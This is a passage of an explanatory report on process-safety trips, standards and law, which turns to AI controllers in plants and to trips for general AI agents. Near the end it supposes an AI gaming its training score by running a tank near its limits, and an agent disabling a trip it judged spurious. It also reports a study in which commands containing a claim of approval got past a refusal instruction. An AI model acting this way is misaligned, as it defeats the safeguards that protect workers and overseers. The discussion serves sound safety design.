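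The safer arrangement puts the safety controllers and their engineering workstation behind a firewall that lets readings out but no commands in. An engineer then has to go to the workstation in person to change a trip, which seems a minor inconvenience because trips rarely change. An owner can also cut the connection entirely, but then the control system can't use the safety sensors' readings.

Deliberate attacks also violate LOPA's assumption that the layers fail independently. An attacker who controls both systems can open the tank's control valve, silence the alarm and disable the trip within the same hour. The tank then overflows as often as such attacks succeed. Even one successful attack every 1,000 years would be 50 times the frequency the owner tolerates, and the trip's PFD of 0.002 would not reduce it. Voting among processors doesn't help either if the attacker changes the program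 in all of them.

Layers without software still protect the plant, however. A small pump limits how fast the tank fills, and a wall around the tank holds a spill. Jeffries and colleagues recommend physical protection such as relief valves, and note that trips built from relays carry less risk of a cyberattack. Dragos considers an attack that causes physical damage much harder than one that only stops production, partly because the attacker has to know the process in detail and find a point that no physical safeguard protects. An owner who replaces a relief valve with a programmable trip therefore gives up some of this protection, even if the trip has a better calculated PFD.

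### What standards and agencies have required since

Before the attack, the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 already required a security risk assessment of the SIS (clause 8.2.4). Derbyshire welcomed this but thought it incomplete, because the standard requires engineers to identify threats but gives too little guidance on designing against them and managing them for the rest of the plant's life. Clause 11.2.12 does require the design to be resilient against the identified risks, but engineers have to find the details in other documents, chiefly IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems.

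A note to clause 8.2.4 also allows the assessment to cover individual SIFs instead of the whole SIS. This seems a mistake when the SIFs share a workstation, since anyone who can use it to change one trip can probably change them all.

This edition is still current, so the main security rules for trips in the process industries predate the cyberattack. Governments have meanwhile passed broader laws. For example, the European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 requires larger refineries and chemical manufacturers to manage cyber risks and report significant incidents. It applies to their information systems in general and sets no specific rules for trips.

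Several other changes in the 2016 edition deal with the sort of neglect that investigators found in 2005. Derbyshire lists these among them:

- An owner must have the SIS assessed periodically while the plant is operating, and not only before it starts up.
- Technicians must carry out a proof test after every repair.
- The site must monitor the quality and consistency of its proof tests, and needs a procedure for approving any postponement.
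- Engineers must review the original hazard study to see whether its assumptions still hold.
- For an SIS older than the standard, the owner must determine that people are designing, maintaining, testing and operating the equipment safely.

A periodic assessment might well have caught the missing padlock if the assessors had understood the switch better than its owners did. None of these rules would have helped much at Texas City, because they apply only to an existing SIS. The hazard study there had to identify overfilling before an SIS could be designed to prevent it. BP's documents set no upper limit for the level in the tower, and the American Petroleum Institute's guide to relief systems did not list overfilling among its 16 causes of excess pressure.

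The institute has since corrected the guide. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, published in March 2025, reports that the 2014 edition treats overfilling as a hazard and requires safer alternatives to open stacks where a vapour cloud could explode. The institute also wrote new standards on trailer siting, fatigue and safety indicators. By then, recipients had satisfactorily dealt with 25 of the 26 recommendations. The remaining one was for OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, to make companies review how reorganisations, staff cuts and budget cuts affect safety.

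The improvements that the CSB singles out would make another overfilled tower less likely or reduce the harm from one, but none is a general requirement for an automatic trip on high level. British guidance after Buncefield did call for large petrol tanks to have an automatic overfill trip separate from the gauge.

### Do separate trips reduce accidents?

Accident reports can't show how often trips work, because investigators see only the trips that failed and the plants that had none. If the switch at Buncefield had worked, the delivery would have stopped, somebody would have repaired the gauge, and few people outside the depot would have heard about it.

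The CSB's *Remote Isolation of Process Equipment* has the same limitation. The agency began the study after explosions at a chemical plant in Port Neches, Texas, in 2019. It reviews incidents in which people could not shut off a leak from a distance, so it can show that the lack of remote shutoff equipment mattered in those cases, but not how often such equipment prevents accidents elsewhere.

Companies hold some of the missing data. According to Derbyshire, the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires sites to collect data on demands and on the reliability of the SIS. The American Petroleum Institute's standard on safety indicators includes demands on safety systems in the third of its four tiers. The first two tiers, which record actual releases, are suitable for nationwide public reporting, but the CSB explains that the third and fourth are for internal use at each site. Records of successful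 trips therefore mostly stay in company files, even though the accidents are public.

Norway's offshore regulator publishes more data than most regulators, but its figures for valves and detectors come from tests, not real demands. Nuclear power is a partial exception, because American reactor operators have to report unplanned automatic shutdowns to their regulator, which publishes them. These reports provide a count of demands, but no comparison with reactors that lack a trip system, because no commercial reactor runs without one.

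No published study appears to compare accident rates at similar plants with and without separate trips. Such a study would be hard to do well. Companies install trips where the hazard is greatest, so equipment with trips might have more accidents than equipment without them even if every trip helped. The companies that install the most trips may also have better maintenance and training. Comparing accident rates before and after a new standard has a similar problem, because other safety measures change too. After Texas City, the industry also adopted safer trailers, better disposal of flammable liquids and limits on working hours.

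A few years of honest records from comparable tanks should be enough to show whether trips help. Suppose 1,000 tanks like the one in the example each have a demand on their trip once a century. Among them there would be about ten demands a year, and without trips each would lead to an overflow. With trips that meet the target, there would be one overflow in 50 years. Even trips that failed one time in ten would cut the total to one a year.

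Confirming the claimed PFD of 0.002 would take far longer, because it requires about 1,500 demands without a failure, or 150 years of records from all 1,000 tanks. Field data could therefore show fairly quickly that trips prevent most overflows, but could hardly distinguish a trip that fails once in 500 demands from one that fails once in 200.

For now, the case for separate trips rests on how they work and on tests of their parts. If a sensor detects a high level and a valve then closes, the tank stops filling, and technicians can check both steps. This is good evidence that a working trip prevents the accident it was designed for, but much weaker evidence for the risk reduction claimed for it in a LOPA. That figure also depends on whether people specified the right trip, put the padlock back after the last test and kept attackers off the network.

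## Who requires independent trips, and what do they cost?

IEC 61511 is a voluntary standard, and IEC sells the full set for 2,088 Swiss francs. It gains legal force only when a government requires companies to follow good engineering practice and its inspectors accept the standard as an example of it.

### How American law makes the standard binding

The main US law is a 1992 process safety management regulation, 29 CFR 1910.119, which the workplace safety regulator OSHA enforces. It applies to processes with listed toxic or reactive chemicals above set quantities, and to most processes with at least 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid.

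The regulation doesn't mention SILs. Its official online text, eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires the employer to document that equipment follows "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" (RAGAGEP). The employer must also test emergency shutdown systems and interlocks, and record who did each test, when, on which device and with what result.

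Employers choose which good practice to follow. In a letter to ISA, OSHA (2000) accepted the society's trip standard, S84, as one such practice but not the only one. *OSHA Endorses ISA-84 Standards for Use in Process Safety Management* (2006) reports that OSHA later accepted the 2004 version, which is IEC 61511 with one added clause. An employer who meets all of this standard's requirements and OSHA's own complies with the law on trips.

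Under OSHA's *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (2016), inspectors presume a violation if an employer departs from a "shall" in the standard it has chosen, though the employer can argue that its own approach is also good practice. Departing from a "should" creates no such presumption. OSHA can also cite employers for skipping tests that only their own, stricter procedures require, which may discourage some from writing such procedures.

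Industry has not always accepted OSHA's reading of the phrase. Kenexis' *5 Things You Should Know About OSHA's Latest PSM Interpretation* reports concerns that the agency was in effect changing the regulation without formal rulemaking.

The law is weakest on whether a plant needs a trip. S84 does not specify when one is necessary, and OSHA leaves that decision to the employer. The employer must still control the hazards it identifies, so the lack of a trip can be a violation, but a missed test is much easier for an inspector to prove. The Texas City refinery had been subject to the regulation for almost 13 years when operators overfilled a tower that had no high-level trip.

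The petrol tank in the example would generally be exempt, because the regulation excludes flammable liquids that are stored in unpressurised tanks and stay below their boiling point without chilling. OSHA could still use the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. In its 2000 letter, OSHA said an employer may violate that clause if a trip falls short of S84 and the resulting hazard could seriously harm employees.

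### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Seveso III directive of 2012 is named after an Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. It requires operators to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents, and to be able to prove this to the authorities. For petrol and similar fuels, these duties apply to sites holding at least 2,500 tonnes. Operators of sites holding at least 25,000 tonnes must also submit a safety report. Authorities must prohibit a site from operating if its preventive measures are seriously deficient.

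The directive does not require IEC 61511 by name. The European electrical standards body adopted the standard in 2004, which made it the obvious benchmark but did not make it compulsory.

Britain applies the same approach through the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 2015, which remained in force after Britain left the EU. HSE and the environmental regulators enforce them jointly and charge operators for the inspectors' time. HSE treats IEC 61511 as good practice, so an operator who uses another method must show that it controls the risk at least as well. The operator of a large petrol depot therefore has stricter legal duties in Britain than under OSHA's regulation, which exempts most of the depot's tanks.

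### Plants older than the standard

OSHA lets owners keep a trip whose design follows an old code if they determine and document that the equipment is designed, maintained, inspected, tested and operated safely. When a standards committee tightens its requirements, OSHA expects existing plants to upgrade only if the new text explicitly applies to them.

*ANSI/ISA standard affects existing SISs* (Summers, 2005) reports that OSHA asked ISA to put a similar provision in S84. Engineers call this provision the grandfather clause. It was the only difference between the 2004 American standard and the international standard, IEC 61511, which adopted it in its 2016 edition. AIChE's *What Grandfather Clause Never Told Me* calls it one of the more controversial topics in the field.

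The clause gives owners less freedom than its nickname suggests. Under draft ISA guidance that Summers describes, owners first confirm that a hazard analysis has established how much risk reduction each function must provide, then confirm that the existing equipment provides it. The clause also covers only the devices, so training, testing, bypass procedures and failure records must meet the current standard, however old the trip is.

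Under the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, an owner may leave an old system "as is" only if records show that it works well enough, according to Chemical Processing's *Does Your Existing SIS Get the Job Done?*. Those records should cover real demands, failures, spurious trips and time in bypass. An owner without them can't justify keeping the system, even if the equipment is sound. Control's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* notes that any changes to the system must meet the current standard, which gives owners some reason not to modify an old trip.

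OSHA has penalised neglect of older controllers. In April 2004, an explosion at a Formosa Plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, killed five workers. The citation that Summers quotes named S84 and concerned controllers installed before 1997. The company had not maintained, inspected or tested them, or controlled access to them. OSHA also cited the company for changing its maintenance staffing without considering whether the remaining staff could do the necessary tests.

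### Two American revisions

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel regulation to protect the public, which applies to about 11,500 facilities. Amendments from 2024 require owners to look for safety gaps between the codes a plant was built to and "the most current version of applicable codes", as quoted in J. J. Keller's *Process hazard analysis*. This makes it harder for owners to overlook how far an old plant has fallen behind, but does not require them to install new trips.

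In February 2026, the EPA proposed dropping this requirement and most of the other 2024 changes to accident prevention. EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention* estimates that the proposal would save companies $235 million to $242 million a year, or about $21,000 per facility on average. The EPA argues partly that data may not be available to show that the requirements reduce accidental releases. That is a weak reason for dropping the comparison with current codes, because most of the records that might show whether better trips help stay in company files. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026).

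OSHA is also considering revising its own regulation. Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026* lists the revision as a long-term action, meaning the agency expects to take no new regulatory step within 12 months.

### What a trip costs

For each trip, the owner pays for a sensor, a valve, a share of the logic solver, and the engineering and documents. In a large pipe, the valve is often the most expensive item. Testing costs continue for the life of the plant. If a site has 200 trips and two technicians each spend four hours a year on every trip, testing takes 1,600 hours, or roughly one person's working year. Trips that nobody can test while the plant is running also need a planned shutdown or extra pipework.

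On a continuous plant, spurious trips can cost more than the trip equipment. For example, a refinery unit that processes 50,000 barrels a day at a margin of $10 a barrel would lose $1 million in a two-day stoppage, not counting any damage or spoiled product. Companies seldom publish their actual shutdown costs, and suppliers of trip equipment have an interest in quoting high figures.

At that price, the spurious trip rates calculated earlier for the different voting schemes have large financial consequences:

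| Voting | Spurious trips | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | Once in 11 years | $88,000 |
| 1oo2 | Once in 6 years | $166,000 |
| 2oo3 | Once in about 110 years | $9,000 |

A second channel adds $78,000 a year in lost production if either channel can stop the unit. Adding a third channel with two-out-of-three voting cuts the loss by $157,000 a year, which could soon pay for the extra equipment.

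Valves are a harder case, because each one added in series can also close by mistake. Before 2016, IEC 61511 generally required three shut-off valves in series for a SIL 3 trip unless automatic diagnostics could find their faults. Generowicz reports that non-compliance was widespread and that most plants fitted two valves, because a third cost more and made lost production more likely. The 2016 edition allows two valves but requires better evidence of how often they fail. This is a sensible trade if plants collect that evidence, because a third identical valve gives little protection against failures with a shared cause.

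### The fired heater

Owners go to some trouble to avoid tripping a fired heater, even when the trip is justified. But if the flow through the heater's tubes stops while the burners stay on, the tubes overheat and may burst. In some refinery heaters, a burst would release hydrogen and toxic hydrogen sulphide into the flames at more than 70 times atmospheric pressure.

The standard protection is a low-flow trip on the fuel. After it acts, operators have to reset the system, purge the furnace of any unburnt gas that might explode, and relight the burners in sequence. Meanwhile, the product may go off specification, or a reactor or distillation column downstream may also need restarting. Marszal, in the Kenexis podcast, calls the cost very significant but gives no figure. Restarts also carry risks, as the accident at Texas City showed.

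Many companies therefore add a gentler response in the BPCS. When the flow drops, perhaps because a pump has failed, the BPCS turns the fuel valve down to a "minimum fire", a small flame that keeps the furnace lit without overheating the tubes. If the spare pump starts in time, operators turn the heat back up without a purge. The companies also delay the main trip so that it acts only if the flow stays low.

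Suppose pump failures interrupt the flow once every two years, and the minimum-fire function works nine times in ten. If the spare pump always starts in time, the trip has to shut the heater down once every 20 years instead of once every two. This reduces lost production and how often safety depends on the trip.

The delay is riskier than the minimum fire, because it also applies when the BPCS has failed and the burners are still at full heat. Marszal notes that tubes can survive a complete loss of flow for many minutes, and in some cases for hours or days. Because the range is so wide, engineers have to calculate how long the tubes in each heater can last. If the tubes would burst after 10 minutes and the trip waits for 15, the trip's PFD for this accident is 1, even if every part works.

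In a layer of protection analysis, a company can claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for the minimum fire, as for other layers in the basic process control system, and only if it documents and tests that layer. Marszal describes companies' documentation of such protections outside the safety instrumented system as "hit or miss". In January 2025, ISA's committee was working on a standard that would require owners to document and test these protections.

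### Do owners buy trips willingly?

Owners have a financial reason to install trips even if no law requires it. Without its trip, the tank in the example would overflow once a century. If one overflow in 20 caused an explosion that cost $100 million, the average loss would be 0.01 × 0.05 × $100 million = $50,000 a year. A trip that meets its target would reduce this to $100 a year. The losses at Texas City were $1.5 billion, 15 times the amount assumed here.

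Owners' behaviour partly supports this view. Engineers were building trips decades before OSHA's regulation, and people from chemical companies helped write the standards. For example, a DuPont engineer chaired ISA's committee when OSHA accepted the 2004 version. According to Summers, a large percentage of automatic shutdowns protect equipment or income, not people. This is the best evidence for a commercial motive, since safety law doesn't require those shutdowns. But it is one expert's impression, and it doesn't show that owners would keep such systems separate or test them without being told to.

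Trips may also let a plant run closer to its limits. If the tank's owner trusted the trip enough to hold the level at 70 per cent instead of 60, the tank would store a sixth more petrol. Any saving on staff is less certain. Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes about five employees, but under LOPA that person would normally count as reducing the risk only tenfold, so the tank would still need its trip. Companies have published little evidence of either benefit.

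There is better evidence that law and disasters have changed what owners do than that insurers have. OSHA's regulation led ISA to fast-track a standard for identifying emergency shutdown systems while it was still writing S84. British regulators called for separate overfill trips on large petrol tanks only after Buncefield. Generowicz writes that plant owners in particular had largely ignored the parts of the trip standard that cover management. Generowicz also writes that accident reports repeatedly found shutdown systems that did not work and safeguards that nobody had commissioned. On insurers, Summers notes only that insurance practices sometimes require companies to follow particular standards.

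Pressure to bypass trips has also persisted. Generowicz says bypasses have contributed to many disasters, and the Formosa explosion was probably one of them. The CSB concluded that an operator had most likely gone to the wrong reactor and used an air hose to override the interlock holding its bottom valve shut. He may have thought the interlock was faulty, so not every bypass is an attempt to save money.

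Both motives are real, but the commercial one seems stronger for buying a trip than for maintaining it. Over five years at a continuous plant, with the accident and spurious trip rates used above, a single-channel trip has about a 35 per cent chance of shutting the plant down for no reason. Without the trip, the chance of an explosion over the same period would be only about 0.25 per cent. A manager who runs the plant for those five years and neglects the trip will therefore probably never see the consequences, but will save money on testing every year. An inspector who asks for the test records gives the manager a reason to do the tests this year.

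## What happens when AI controls part of a plant?

Several plants now use a learned controller for part of the basic process control system's (BPCS) work and have left their trips unchanged. An ordinary controller follows a formula that an engineer chose, whereas a learned controller follows rules that a computer worked out from data or by practising on a simulated plant. Even the learned controller's makers may not know what it will do in every situation. These plants are the closest existing case to an AI agent with a safety instrumented system, because separate equipment can stop the process when the controller makes a mistake.

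### A distillation column in Japan

The best-documented case is a column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two of its valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers could not do this, partly because rain and snow suddenly changed the air temperature, which disturbed the column.

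The automation company Yokogawa and the plant's owner, then JSR and now ENEOS Materials, gave the job to a program trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a score. The program practised on a simulator, and engineers then checked its decisions against past and live data from the plant. Yokogawa (2022) announced that the program set the valves itself for 35 days in early 2022 and that the plant shipped the product. Operators would have made about 3,400 rounds of adjustments in that time.

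The existing interlocks and other safety functions stayed in service, and the companies planned in advance how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. After almost a year of AI control, ENEOS Materials agreed to adopt the program officially, according to Yokogawa (2023).

Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored, reports that the program spent six months recommending valve settings before it controlled anything. Operators typed in the settings they accepted. The program now works within rule-based limits, and operators can switch it off and return to conventional control. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said it had run for more than four years without model-related problems and had cut steam use by about 40 per cent compared with manual control. He also said the AI "was never the only safety barrier".

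Four good years are a strong result for a controller but weak evidence about rare failures. With no failures in four years, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 0.75 a year. Confirming a rate of 0.1 a year, which most companies assume for an ordinary control loop, would take 30 years without a failure on one column. The published accounts also don't report how often the column's trips had to act before and after the change, so readers can't tell whether the trips were needed more or less often under the AI.

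### Systems that act and systems that advise

AI can enter a control loop at different points. At the petrol tank, it could set the inlet valve directly. It could also change the target level from 60 to 65 per cent and let the ordinary controller move the valve, or just suggest the new target to the operator. Yokogawa's program in Yokkaichi sets the valves directly, so nobody has to approve a move first.

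Yokogawa has since installed several such agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they control the removal of acid gases from natural gas. They too trained on a simulator and rely on the plant's existing safety functions. Yokogawa (2025) reports initial savings of 10 to 15 per cent in steam and in amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and much less manual intervention. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

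Honeywell (2026) says its Experion Cognition platform makes recommendations and has agents that can act on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal conditions. The company describes a live demonstration at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. In pilots, the platform made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarms.

Emerson has limited its AI to giving advice. It introduced a generative AI adviser built into its Ovation control system for power and water plants (Emerson, 2025), then added agents that diagnose problems and recommend changes (Emerson, 2026). The agents act only with human approval, according to Processing Magazine's *Emerson launches Ovation AI Agents to revolutionize power and water operations*.

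| System | Task | Who decides | Status when announced or last reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokogawa, Yokkaichi | Sets two valves on a distillation column | AI | In routine production (2026) |
| Yokogawa, Fadhili | Controls acid gas removal | AI | Commissioned, under evaluation (October 2025) |
| Honeywell, Ruwais | Predicts and resolves abnormal conditions | AI or operator | Proof of concept, with sales planned for the third quarter (June 2026) |
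| Emerson Virtual Advisor | Analyses data and advises | Operator | Launched (July 2025) |
| Emerson AI Agents | Diagnose problems and recommend changes | Operator | Introduced (July 2026) |

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the vendors and their customers, who have an incentive to publicise successes. It is good evidence that the products exist, and some of it helps explain how they work, but it is poor evidence of how often they go wrong.

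An agent that acts for the operator also changes the layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The tank's analysis credits the operator with stopping nine overfills in ten. If an agent in the BPCS takes over the response to the alarm, that credit needs a new justification, because the agent may share a processor with the failed level loop. If it also reads the stuck gauge, its data won't show that the pump needs to stop. Having an operator approve each action helps only if the operator has another source of information and enough time to use it. Honeywell expects its product to widen each operator's responsibilities, which could leave less time for these checks.

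### Guidance from nine agencies

In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven partner agencies published advice for owners who want to use AI in operational technology (OT), the equipment that controls physical processes. The advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), uses the Purdue model, a common way of dividing a plant's equipment into levels. Level 0 is the sensors and valves, level 1 the local controllers, level 2 the control room systems and level 3 the systems that oversee a whole site. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks.

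The agencies say that predictive machine learning models typically run at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. This isn't a rule, and Emerson's generative adviser, which is part of the control system, is already closer to the process than that.

The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. It is less clear how far this warning extends beyond language models. The same document lists "maintaining a known safe state" among the uses of small predictive models in local controllers, and the agencies do not explain how that differs from a safety decision.

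For control in general, their voluntary guidance advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. An AI-enabled process should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation at set thresholds. Owners should also add the AI's new failure modes to their existing functional safety procedures. The Yokkaichi column has a fallback and limits on what the AI can do, but no person approves the AI's moves. That seems a reasonable way to apply the advice when the AI controls two valves and the process has its own interlocks, though a cautious inspector might disagree.

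### Machine learning in the safety standards

Functional safety standards assume that engineers can specify what a program should do and check that it does so. The tank's trip logic has 32 combinations of inputs to test. If a learned controller reads 20 measurements, each rounded to one of ten values, it has 10<sup>20</sup> combinations. At a million tests a second, testing them all would take about 3 million years.

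The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, the part on software, recommends against using AI for fault correction at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above, and contains little else about AI. ISO and IEC therefore published a technical report in 2024, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for developing one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. The Yokkaichi column is an example of the last of these.

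TR 5469 also sorts AI technologies by how well engineers can assure them. In Class I, existing safety standards are sufficient. In Class II, engineers can identify other methods to cover what those standards do not. In Class III, no known set of methods is enough. The classes help engineers decide what to attempt, but a technical report contains no requirements that an assessor could check. A follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was still a draft in 2025, is meant to supply them, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

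The third edition of IEC 61508-3, now close to publication, will have a separate annex of guidance on data-driven systems, according to IEC. The catalogue entry doesn't define the term. In the 2010 edition, the term covered ready-made programs that engineers adapt to a plant by supplying data, which differ from programs that a computer learns from data. The new edition moves data configuration out of the annex, which suggests but doesn't prove that the remaining guidance is closer to machine learning. Even if it is, guidance alone would not be a route to certification.

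The new edition also adds requirements for regression testing, which may matter more in practice. Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a change to confirm that nothing else has broken. An engineer who edits one line of trip logic can often tell which functions it affects, but retraining a model can change its response to any input, so earlier test results are only weak evidence of how the retrained model will behave.

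All this favours the arrangement that plants have chosen, with the learned controller in the BPCS and separate from the trip. The controller can improve with each retraining without any change to the trip's short program. If the model were part of the trip, every retraining would need the same checks as any other change to a trip.

### Identical commands, opposite answers

Language models add another problem, because people can give them commands in ordinary words. Whether a command is safe may depend on the condition of the machine, which is not stated in the command. For example, "Open inlet valve for filling" is fine when a mixing tank is half full but dangerous when it is 96 per cent full.

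Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) built a test from such cases in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*. They wrote 15 pairs of machine states, each with a command that is safe in one state and unsafe in the other. The pairs involve a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. In 12 of them, the two states differ in only one value, such as the tank level or whether a door is locked.

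They gave the pairs to four small open-weight models. Each model had to allow or deny the command, first from the text alone, then with the machine's rules added, and finally with both the rules and the current state. They asked every question five times and took the most frequent answer. A pair counted as correct only if the model got both cases right.

The last column of the table covers 50 individual cases, including the 30 from the pairs. Because 33 of the 50 are unsafe, a model can score 33 by denying everything, so the pairs are a better measure of whether it can tell safe cases from unsafe ones.

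| Decision maker | Pairs correct, text only | Pairs correct, with rules | Pairs correct, with rules and state | Cases correct, with rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 | 4 | 28 of 50 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 | 13 | 48 of 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 | 0 | 34 of 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 | 11 | 43 of 50 |
| Plain rule evaluator | – | – | 15 | 50 of 50 |

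Without the state, the model receives the same input for both halves of a pair, so the few successes came from random variation between calls. No model, however capable, could reliably do better. If a model allows a given command with probability q, it is right in the safe state with probability q and in the unsafe state with probability 1 − q, so on average it gets exactly one of the two right.

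When the models are given the state, the results depend on the model. Taukoor and colleagues also swapped the two states in each pair, which reversed the right answers. Mistral Small then got 14 pairs right and Qwen got 11, so both were responding to the values and not just to the presence of extra text. Llama denied nearly everything even with the state. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than these four and would probably score higher.

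Mistral Small made two errors, allowing one unsafe command and denying one safe command. Missing one unsafe command in 33 is a failure rate of about 0.03, which is 15 times the 0.002 allowed for the tank trip. The comparison is very rough, since even a random sample of that size would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.16.

The rule evaluator is an ordinary program that compares the state with the rules. It got everything right, but Taukoor and colleagues point out that the same rules had defined the right answers. Its score confirms that the inputs were sufficient, but doesn't show whether the rules would keep real equipment safe. The evaluator does much the same job as a trip's logic solver. Once somebody has written the rule and connected the sensor, using a language model to apply the rule has no benefit and adds a possible source of error.

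Filters that screen text for harmful content did not solve the problem. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also flagged 26 of 49 commands labelled harmless. It had no information about the machine when it screened either group. In a separate test, Mistral 7B translated commands into controller changes. Instructing it to refuse unsafe requests stopped it from proposing 23 out-of-range changes and 20 changes meant to bypass a protection, but had no effect on the ten commands that merely included a claim of approval.

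The study is small, and Taukoor and colleagues wrote the commands and most of the rules themselves. Only the filling station's rules came from a real controller. No command ran on real or simulated equipment, and the state was always complete, current and correct. If a stuck gauge showed room in a full tank, both the rule evaluator and the language model would open the tank's valve. Taukoor and colleagues therefore advise designers to validate where the state comes from, make sure it cannot change between the check and the action, and keep the controller's independent interlocks.

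### Better control and the need for a trip

If AI controls a process better than people or conventional software, the trip should be needed less often. Suppose a learned controller cut dangerous failures of the tank's level loop from 0.1 to 0.01 a year. The risk reduction factor required of the trip would then fall from 500 to 50, which lowers the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

The owner could not claim this under IEC 61511, which does not allow owners to assume a failure rate below 0.0876 a year for any control loop not built to the safety standard. Proving the claim would also take about 300 years of tank operation without a dangerous failure. A company with 100 similar tanks could accumulate that in three years, but only if they all used the same controller throughout, without changes, in similar conditions.

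A better controller also can't prevent every failure of the loop. In Chambers and Pearson's example, the controller causes only 15 per cent of the loop's dangerous failures, and the sensor and valve cause the rest. Even with a perfect controller, the tank would still have 0.085 failures a year.

A learned controller might do more than that by detecting faulty instrument readings. At Texas City, for example, software could have compared the tower's inflow and outflow every second. If the tank's controller caught every sensor fault and made no mistakes of its own, only the valve failures would remain, and the loop would fail half as often. The trip would still have to reduce the risk by a factor of 250, which is SIL 2.

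Even that gain could disappear if operators get less practice. CISA warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment manually. If the operator's chance of missing the tank's alarm rose from 0.1 to 0.3 while loop failures halved, the tank would need its trip 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 times a year, more often than the original 0.01. The required factor would rise from 500 to 750. These figures are illustrative, but because AI control can change both the loop's failure rate and the operator's response, an owner has to recalculate the whole scenario before relaxing the trip.

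### Demands the trip was not designed for

A new controller can make the trip's specification wrong about the causes, frequency or speed of demands, even if nobody touches the trip.

Frequency is the easiest to check. Suppose a retrained controller loses control of the tank's level once a month instead of once in ten years. If the operator still catches nine cases in ten, the trip has to act 1.2 times a year, and the tank overflows about once in 400 years instead of once in 50,000. With more than one demand a year, the trip would also normally fall under the criteria for continuous mode. Staff would probably notice monthly alarms, but they could easily go years without noticing an increase from once in ten years to once in two years.

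A trip can also fail because the tank fills too quickly. If the owner lets the AI run three pumps instead of one to fill the tank faster, the level may rise three times as fast, which leaves the trip 3.3 minutes to stop the flow instead of ten. A trip that takes four minutes would then be too late every time, even if every part worked. A physical limit on how many pumps can run at once would solve this more reliably than training the AI not to run them together.

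A learned controller may also cause combinations of errors that the original hazard study ruled out as too unlikely. If two valves have separate controllers, the study may treat a mistake in both as a rare coincidence. A single program that sets both, as in Yokkaichi, can get them wrong at the same time. Such a program needs a new hazard study that covers the case where it moves all its valves to their worst positions at once, including whether a trip exists for the result.

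An AI can learn to run a process close to its limits because of how it is scored in training. If the tank's AI gains points for storing petrol and loses them only when the trip acts, it may learn to hold the level at 88 per cent. The trip would seldom act, so the record would look excellent. But the alarm at 80 per cent would sound constantly, so the operator's response to it would no longer count as a layer of protection, and even a small disturbance would cause a demand on the trip. A fixed upper limit on the target level would prevent this, provided the AI can't change it.

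The commands the AI can send also need limits. An agent that works through the operator's screens may be able to send bypass and reset commands to the safety system. It could then disable a trip that interrupted its work, perhaps after correctly concluding that most trips are spurious. Owners can prevent this by giving the agent an account that cannot send those commands, and by requiring a person to turn a key at the safety system before any bypass takes effect.

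## Can a trip be specified for a general-purpose AI agent?

The learned controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili each adjust a known process, so engineers can set its limits in advance. A general-purpose agent may write code, send messages and spend money on the same day. To give it a trip, its owner would need the same specification as for the petrol tank: a quantity to measure, a limit, a final element that can stop the action, a safe state, and enough time to reach that state.

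### The parts of a trip

The table applies most of this specification to eight kinds of harm.

| Harm | Quantity and limit | Final element | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overspending | Dollars paid per day | The bank's payment system | No further payments |
| Flooding a website with requests | Requests per minute | A gateway that drops the excess | Requests wait or fail |
| Contact with unapproved computers | Address, checked against a list | A firewall | No connection |
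| Deleting data | Number of records, which may be zero | Permissions in the storage system | The data stays |
| A machine hitting someone | Speed, force, distance | Motor drives and brakes | Usually standstill, with any load supported |
| Deception | None | None | Unclear |
| Bad advice | None when the agent gives it | None | Silence, which can also do harm |
| Harm spread over many permitted steps | Often none, since each step is within its limit | None for the combination | Depends on the steps |

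Spending, requests, connections, deletions and machine motion produce a number or an address that equipment outside the agent can read. Checking it against a limit takes no judgement, so the trip logic can be as simple as the tank's.

Deception does not produce a number that could trigger a trip. A mail server handles true and false sentences the same way, and whether a false sentence is a lie depends on what the agent had reason to believe. The harm from bad advice may appear only months later, after someone has bought the wrong pension or ignored a symptom.

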